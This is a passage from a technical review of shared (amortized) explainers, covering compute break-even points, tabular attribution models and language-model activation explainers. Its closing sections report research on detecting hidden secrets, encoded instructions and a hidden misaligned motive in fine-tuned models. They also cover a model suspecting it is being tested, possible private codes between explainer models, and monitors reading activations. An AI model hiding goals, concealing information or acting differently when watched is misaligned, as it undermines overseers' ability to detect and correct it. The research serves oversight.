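With 50 dropout runs and 5,000 LIME samples, declining to explain half of the inputs reduces computation to 0.51 of what explaining all of them would take. The remaining explanations were usually more stable, meaning that added noise changed the order of the features less. For a random forest explained with TreeSHAP, declining half raised the rank correlation between explanations of clean and noisy inputs from 0.821 to 0.937 on a dataset of dry beans, and from 0.740 to 0.777 on one of wines. But for a neural network explained with LIME, the correlation on the wine data fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

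The TreeSHAP results cast doubt on the other proposal. TreeSHAP computes a tree model's Shapley values without sampling, so more queries could not make them more precise, yet they were unstable on uncertain inputs. That instability comes from the model, not from a lack of computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead estimate the shared explainer's error, which extra queries can reduce. The model's uncertainty can also differ from the explainer's error, since a model may be confident about an input that its shared explainer has never learned to handle.

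## When training a shared explainer pays for itself

A shared explainer takes little compute to run, but it has to explain enough inputs to save more compute than its training used. The number of inputs needed depends mostly on which per-instance method it replaces.

### The break-even point

Suppose a user wants to explain N inputs for k classes each. A per-instance method that fits a separate explanation for each class takes time t per fit, so the total is Nkt. A shared explainer takes time T to train and s for each forward pass. If it returns the maps for all classes together, its total is T + Ns. If it takes the class as an input, it needs one pass per class and the total is T + Nks. Setting the costs equal gives the break-even number of inputs:

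$$N^*=\frac{T}{kt-s}\ \text{(all classes in one pass)}\qquad N^*=\frac{T}{k(t-s)}\ \text{(one pass per class)}$$

A fit usually takes far longer than a forward pass, so both come to about T/(kt). Explaining twice as many classes therefore halves the number of inputs needed. If the denominator is zero or negative, training never saves time overall.

The formulas change for RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP because each query returns the scores of all classes, so one set of queries is enough for every class. A shared explainer that returns all maps at once then breaks even at T/(t − s), whatever k is. One that takes the class as an input breaks even at T/(t − ks), which rises with k.

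### Measured running times

Stalder and colleagues timed six methods on one P100 graphics card, using 210 VOC pictures and 1,000 COCO pictures. The times cover the masks for every labelled class in each picture. Training their explainer took up to 12 hours on VOC and up to two days on COCO. The per-picture times in the table are the VGG-16 totals divided by the number of pictures. The break-even numbers assume the longest training times, so they are upper limits for a single training run.

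| Method | VOC, seconds per picture | VOC, break-even pictures | COCO, seconds per picture | COCO, break-even pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 102 | 420 | 122 | 1,400 |
| iGOS++ | 51 | 850 | 104 | 1,700 |
| RISE | 22 | 2,000 | 22 | 8,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.052 | 3.0 million | 0.083 | 3.5 million |
| Shared explainer | 0.038 | – | 0.034 | – |

Both test sets are too small for training a shared explainer to save time over extremal perturbations. That method took just under six hours for the 210 VOC pictures, about half the longest training time. For the full COCO test set of about 41,000 pictures, however, extremal perturbations would take 58 days, while the shared explainer would take two days to train and 23 minutes to run.

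Grad-CAM is so fast that saving time is hardly a reason to replace it. With ResNet-50 on VOC, it took 10 seconds for all 210 pictures and the shared explainer took 11, so the shared explainer would never make up for the time spent training it. The only reason to use it would be its masks.

The figures also give some indication of how cost depends on k. RISE took the same time per picture on both datasets, while iGOS++ took twice as long on COCO, presumably because COCO pictures have more labelled classes. But extremal perturbations slowed by only a fifth. If they take 102 seconds per class on VOC, the break-even point falls from about 420 pictures for one class to 85 for five and 22 for all twenty. These numbers are somewhat too low because some of the timed pictures had more than one labelled class.

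Schinagl and colleagues themselves report break-even points for AHA, the explainer trained on deletion and insertion curves. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. In elapsed time, AHA makes up for its training after 1,190 explanations compared with MDA, 14,070 compared with TIS and 19,190 compared with ViT-CX, which scores image patches by their effect on the prediction. The per-image times come from a single GPU, so if all the GPUs are similar, the break-even points for a user who pays by the GPU-hour are four times as high, at about 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000. Refining each map for three steps raises the elapsed-time break-even point against TIS to about 26,000.

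A faster per-instance method can delay the break-even point more than any change to the shared explainer. Given the times Chuang and colleagues report for the Adult table, and assuming an hour of training, the shared explainer CoRTX would break even with SHAP after about 3,600 rows and with the faster SHEAR after about 258,000.

### Error at equal compute

Comparing break-even times assumes that the explanations are equally good, which they rarely are. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert and colleagues instead compared errors at a fixed amount of computation. They explained a vision transformer's predictions on ImageNette, with 196 patches per image, and measured error against KernelSHAP runs of one million queries.

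KernelSHAP used its default of 2,440 queries per image. The shared explainer was trained on KernelSHAP labels made with 2,257 queries per image, and the compute for the other 183 went to training it. One pass over the training data takes about as much compute as 3.65 queries per image, so 183 queries cover 50 passes. The shared explainer had lower error than KernelSHAP at every dataset size tested, from 250 images to about 10,000, and its advantage grew with dataset size. It also did better on images outside the training set at most sizes.

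This accounting leaves out the labels that Covert and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. If they labelled all 1,962 validation images with as many queries each as the training images, those labels would add about a fifth to the queries needed for the full dataset, but would take nearly eight times as many queries as labelling 250 images. They report that sharing still gives a significant benefit after counting validation, but I would trust the result for 250 images least.

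The break-even point also depends on how accurate the explanations have to be. Labels made with 512 queries each produced an explainer about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000. Making these labels and training for 50 passes took about 695 queries for each of the 9,469 training images, or 6.6 million in total. If the explainer is equally accurate on new images, a user who needs the accuracy of 20,000 queries breaks even after about 330 images. A user who would otherwise run KernelSHAP with its default of 2,440 queries breaks even after about 2,700 images, and one who would use 512 queries does so after about 12,900, although the shared explainer would be more accurate in both cases.

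FastSHAP had a similar error at equal compute and was slightly more accurate at the largest budget. LIME and Banzhaf values gained less from sharing. Their squared error fell, but the order of features within each image became less accurate than in the noisy labels. Covert and colleagues attribute this to a few images with very large attributions, which dominate the training loss. Rescaling every label to the same length improved the order modestly, at least for the noisier LIME labels.

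### The threshold for data valuation

Covert and colleagues also applied their method to data valuation, which scores each training example by how much it improves a model's accuracy. The score can be a Shapley value in which training examples take the place of features. Estimating each example's score separately is slow because each query requires training a model on a subset of the data.

They conclude that sharing is generally more efficient with a moderate number of data points, which for data valuation means more than 1,000. On the tabular datasets Adult and MiniBooNE (particle physics), with 50 samples per data point, sharing helped little with 250 points but increasingly as the number approached 10,000. At that size, the shared estimates still had a correlation of about 0.9 with the reference. On CIFAR-10, with five samples per image, sharing greatly reduced squared error from 1,000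 images upward but improved correlation only from 5,000. With all 50,000 images, the correlation was 0.81 for the shared network and 0.58 for the separate estimates.

The threshold is therefore only a rough guide, and it depends on the measure. These comparisons also give both methods the same number of samples but leave out the computation needed to train and tune the shared network, which Covert and colleagues consider negligible compared with that needed to produce the labels. Feature attribution may need fewer examples than data valuation because each image provides 196 values per class to learn from, while each data point in a valuation provides only one.

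### Costs outside the formula

T usually covers one successful training run. If finding good settings takes r runs and preparing a surrogate for masked inputs takes U, the numerator becomes rT + U. Ten runs would raise the VOC break-even against extremal perturbations from about 420 images to 4,200. Tuning takes less compute when runs can reuse the labels, as in *Stochastic Amortization*, where a further full run takes about 183 queries per image, or 7.5% of the budget in the matched comparison.

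The comparison should include U only if the per-instance method can run without the surrogate. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on randomly masked images and used the resulting surrogate for both KernelSHAP and the shared explainer, so U is the same for both. For a user who would otherwise run Grad-CAM on the original classifier, U counts in full.

Training an explainer takes more memory than running it. Covert and colleagues' explainer has 105 million trainable weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's two running averages take about 1.7 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Stalder and colleagues' method also requires keeping the explained model in memory and passing gradients through it, whereas a user with precomputed labels can train the explainer alone.

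Extremal perturbations, a per-instance method, and Stalder and colleagues' shared explainer both need gradients from the explained model. If the model returns only scores, a user can still run RISE or KernelSHAP, or train a shared explainer on KernelSHAP labels. At 512 queries for each ImageNette training image, producing those labels takes 4.8 million queries before the first explanation, which could be expensive if the provider charges per query. Schinagl and colleagues add that the owner of a proprietary model may not release representative data to train on.

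### An audit, a live stream and a weekly update

An auditor who examines a few hundred decisions of one model will usually do better with a per-instance method, which needs no training set. Training a shared explainer can be the better choice when the audit covers many classes or a whole dataset. For example, 22 pictures are enough to justify training if the alternative is to compute extremal perturbations for all twenty VOC classes on each picture.

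For a live stream, the delay matters as well as the total computing time. At one picture per second, extremal perturbations would need about 102 P100 cards to keep up with VOC pictures, and each user would still wait 102 seconds. The shared explainer needs one card and would break even in about seven minutes. *GRAIL* (2026) reports that computing an exact attribution takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. A day's recording has roughly 100,000 beats, so explaining all of them would take about three weeks. A learned explainer is about 1,000 times faster and would need half an hour. Assuming a day of training, it would break even after about 4,800 beats. However, it was less faithful than the exact method on synthetic data with little signal.

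If the owner updates the model every week, the shared explainer has to reach its break-even point every week. On COCO, it has to explain about 8,000 pictures between updates to beat RISE. The user would also need a per-instance method for two days each week while the new explainer trains.

The user could instead keep the old explainer and refine its map for each input. Schinagl and colleagues tested this on related architectures and on one retrained model. By their timings, three refinement steps add 0.531 seconds per image, so retraining for 4.5 hours saves time only if the user explains more than about 30,500 images before the next update. This comparison covers only time, and refinement did not always match the accuracy of an explainer trained for the model.

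Another way to reduce retraining is to use one training run for several models. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues train the ability to explain once on ImageNet, then add it to models fine-tuned for other datasets (*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, 2025). They put the break-even point against KernelSHAP at 1.41 million explanations in total, or 141,000 for each of ten target datasets. With a hundred targets, it would be about 14,100 each, provided the ability transferred equally well to all of them.

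## Explainers shared across datasets and models

A shared explainer for one dataset can store what it learns about that dataset in its weights. On a table of incomes, for example, it can learn that the first column is age and how the explained model responds to age. In another table the first column may be blood pressure, so an explainer for both tables cannot rely on either fact. The user has to supply information about the new data and the new model as part of the input, and the explainer's accuracy depends on how much they can supply.

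### Attributions without access to the model

A person refused a loan may want to know why, but banks rarely let outsiders query their models. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) examines what explanations are possible with only a table of applicants and the model's prediction for each. The other explainers discussed so far need access to the explained model, at least during training.

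ExplainerPFN builds on TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN is a transformer trained on many synthetic tables. It receives a new table with some rows labelled and predicts the other labels without any change to its weights. ExplainerPFN predicts Shapley values instead of labels, and learns from artificial tasks made in four steps:

1. Draw a random causal graph, in which variables depend on one another and on noise, and generate rows of data from it.
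2. Pick some of the variables as features and another as a yes-or-no target, and discard the rest.
3. Train a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict the target.
4. Compute that network's Shapley values for every row, exactly if there are few features and by sampling feature orders otherwise.

The explainer receives the features and the small network's predictions and learns to output the Shapley values. To score a feature, it moves that column and the prediction to the front of the table, so the same weights work for any column. A final correction adjusts the scale and, as in FastSHAP, makes each row's attributions add up to the right total.

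Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 real tables that it had not trained on, with a random forest as the explained model. They compared it with surrogates that had learned from 2 to 10 exact explanations of the same forest. ExplainerPFN had none, and its attributions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the exact Shapley values. The surrogates' averages over the 11 tables were:

| Surrogate | 2 explanations | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
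|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

ExplainerPFN therefore did about as well as the better surrogates did with six to eight explanations. Its scores ranged from 0.90 on a table of banknotes to 0.10 on its worst table, and tended to be lower on tables with more features. It beat every surrogate on three tables, but on another it scored 0.40 while two surrogates reached 0.96 with ten explanations.

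For the random forest, the highest correlation a surrogate reached with two explanations was 0.41, which doesn't support Fonseca and Stoyanovich's claim that surrogates can be highly accurate with as few as two. But a user who can get ten exact explanations would usually do better with a surrogate than with ExplainerPFN, so ExplainerPFN is mainly for people who can't get any.

### Why predictions alone cannot settle the attribution

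Fonseca and Stoyanovich themselves raise a more basic objection. Models with the same predictions can have different Shapley values, so a table of predictions is not enough to determine the right attribution.

The polar bear example can also be written as a table with one column for "bear" and one for "snow", which always have the same value. One model uses only the snow column and another uses only the bear column. Both output 1 when bear and snow are present, and both average 0.1 over the table. When hidden values are replaced with values from random other rows, the first model again gets Shapley values of 0.9 for snow and 0 for bear, and the second gets the reverse. An explainer that receives only the table and the predictions has identical inputs for both models, so it must give the same answer for both, and that answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

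ExplainerPFN is trained to output the average attribution over the models that its training makes plausible. If snow models and bear models were equally common in training, the ideal output would be 0.45 for each column, which is wrong for both kinds of model. If 80% were snow models, it would be 0.72 for snow and 0.18 for bear. The attributions for the same table and model therefore depend on how the researchers generated their synthetic tasks, and longer training would not change that.

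Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe their target as "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". How serious the objection is depends on how the Shapley value is defined. The formula in their paper scores a visible feature by the average prediction over all rows that share its value, as with FastSHAP's surrogate. Under this definition, both models get 0.45 for each column, and a large enough table would determine these values because they depend only on the data and the predictions. However, SHAP estimators like those that produced the training labels normally fill hidden features from other rows regardless of the visible ones, and the objection applies in full to the values they produce.

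A high attribution from ExplainerPFN is evidence that the predictions vary with a column in this table, in a way that usually accompanied a high Shapley value in the synthetic tasks. That can be a good reason to investigate a model or demand access to it, but it is poor evidence about which of two related columns the model uses. If ethnicity and postcode are closely linked among a bank's applicants, a model that uses only postcode may get a high attribution for ethnicity. A low attribution for ethnicity would not show that the model ignores it. Changing ethnicity while keeping postcode fixed, and querying the model again, would directly test whether the model uses ethnicity.

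In one of the paper's examples, Fonseca and Stoyanovich used ExplainerPFN to explain a model that predicts whether people in Alabama have public health insurance from their age, education, income and sex. The estimates had a correlation of 0.32 with the exact Shapley values. Agreement was strong for education and income but weaker for sex, and ExplainerPFN overstated the contribution of age. An auditor looking for age or sex discrimination would therefore be relying on its least reliable estimates.

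### Tabular models that explain their own predictions

The identifiability problem does not arise in the same way if the network that makes the predictions also explains them. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built such a network, ShapPFN. It extends ViaSHAP, a method that Alkhatib and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model computes its prediction from its own attributions. ViaSHAP had not been applied to foundation models that handle new tables. For an input x with F features, ShapPFN outputs a base value and one attribution per feature for each class, and adds them up:

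$$f(x)=\text{base}+\sum_{i=1}^{F}\phi_i(x)$$

The right total does not make these numbers Shapley values. In the two-patch image, with a base of 0.1, attributions of 0.8 for A and 0 for B give the correct score of 0.9 for the full picture, and so do the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.3. ShapPFN therefore has a second loss term, which tests the attributions on m random subsets S of the features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shap}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S}w_S\Bigl(\text{base}+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(x_k^S)\Bigr)^2$$

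Here x_k^S is the input with every feature outside S replaced by that feature's value from a random row, and w_S is KernelSHAP's weight. With only A visible, the attributions 0.8 and 0 predict a score of 0.9, but the actual score is 0.5. With only B visible, they predict 0.1, and the actual score is 0.3. The average squared error of these attributions is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the Shapley values.

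This term is close to FastSHAP's loss, except that the scores come from the network itself rather than a frozen model. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the attributions more accurate or by making the network's predictions simpler to explain. In tuning runs, raising the term's weight from 1 to 50 lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.829 to 0.777 and made the attributions worse.

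At a suitable weight, ShapPFN lost no accuracy on average compared with a similar network without attributions. Both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.848 on a standard set of tables, while the larger TabPFN v2 scored 0.872.

Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's attributions with KernelSHAP's on 14 tables with few features. The R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.963. It was only 0.179 for a version trained without the second loss term, so the additive design contributes little by itself. ShapPFN was about 1,400 times faster on a typical table. It was trained on 256,000 synthetic tables with two to five features each, but the comparison included tables with about ten. KernelSHAP was too slow to check wider tables, so the quality of ShapPFN's attributions on them is unknown.

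ShapPFN explains only its own predictions. A bank could replace its model with ShapPFN, but a regulator could not use ShapPFN to explain the bank's existing model. If the regulator gave ShapPFN the bank's decisions as labels, the attributions would explain an imitation of the bank's model, and the identifiability objection would apply again.

### Answering questions about a model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token in a text. Activations give an explainer more information than predictions do, and their format is much the same whether the text is a film review or a computer program. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions in ordinary language about a model's activations, and trained a language model to do it. The answers can concern anything the activations may represent, such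 as the tone the model has been told to adopt, so they are not attributions in the usual sense.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers of this kind for a wider range of questions. Each one is a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains. The user runs the explained model on a text, copies the activations from one layer and asks the explainer a question that begins with a placeholder token for each copied vector. At placeholder i, the copied vector v_i changes the explainer's own activation h_i to

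$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The added vector has the direction of v_i and the length of h_i. The explainer can therefore accept vectors from different layers, and differences between two models' activations, without separate calibration.

The training set has about a million examples of three tasks:

| Task | Activations come from | The explainer has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | A conversation in which the assistant has been given a role or a tone | An answer such as "Formal and professional" |
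| Classification | The end of a text | Yes or no, for example to whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | A run of 1 to 20 tokens | The 1 to 20 tokens before or after the run |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

The main tests used models that Karvonen and colleagues or other researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden knowledge or behaviour. The explainers had trained only on activations from the models before fine-tuning. In one test, copies of Gemma 2 gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The explainer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, the model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the explainer scored 59%, compared with 52% for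 the best such method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, a method that only prompts the model outperformed the explainer.

More varied training data helped. The explainer trained on all three tasks did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Replacing some of the labelled questions with context prediction still improved most scores when the total number of examples was held fixed.

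The explainers do not transfer to models in general. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate one for each of four base models, and every fine-tuned model in the tests was derived from one of these four. The tests suggest that an explainer can still work after some changes to its original model, which would reduce the retraining that regular updates require. But narrow fine-tuning changes a model much less than a full round of commercial training does.

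### Fluent answers without support

An explainer may answer correctly by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that text, without revealing anything about how the explained model interpreted it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites this problem, text inversion, as a reason such explainers are hard to evaluate.

Asking an explainer about facts that the text does not contain can test whether it only reconstructs the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave them only a person's name and asked the explainer for details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models, against 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The explainers therefore do more than reconstruct the text, but they miss most of what the models learned. The open-weight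 models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, though some of that knowledge may not be present in the activations after the name alone.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their explainers often guess wrong. The explainers aren't trained to express uncertainty, so their guesses read like well-founded answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also finds faults in the conversational training data and the context-prediction task. It proposes using activations from several layers and positions, training on text the explained model wrote, and adding the activations more strongly.

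A plausible answer is weak evidence that an explainer is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several kinds of explanation method produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a standard statistical analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For an activation explainer, one such test would be to ask the same question about activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably comes from the explainer rather than the activations.

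Even a correct answer may not explain the model's behaviour. For example, an activation can contain the user's gender without the model using it to produce that reply.

### Training on reconstruction

LatentQA needs questions whose answers the researchers already know, which restricts the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Both train to reduce

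$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\|h-R(z)\|^2\bigr]$$

After training, the reconstructed activations accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that this loss does not require the text to be legible, let alone accurate. The two models could in principle develop a private code, much as L2X's selector and predictor can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both models from ordinary text summaries and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

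False claims are a bigger problem. The verbaliser made them at a substantial rate, which hardly changed during training even though reconstruction improved. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. These findings all concern claims about the input text. Claims about what the model believes or intends cannot be checked against that text, and it is uncertain whether the same patterns hold for them.

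Interventions provide better evidence for some of those claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The edit changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it took the users for Russian speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated but the answers had not.

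Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes how the company has used the method in safety tests before releasing models. The explanations suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. In a separate exercise, automated auditors tried to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the training data that had caused it. They succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it. Anthropic says the explanations can be wrong and that it tries to corroborate findings independently before fully trusting them. The verbaliser also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which in May 2026 took too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training.

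Anthropic's interpretability team has since given safety work of this kind more priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only written text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
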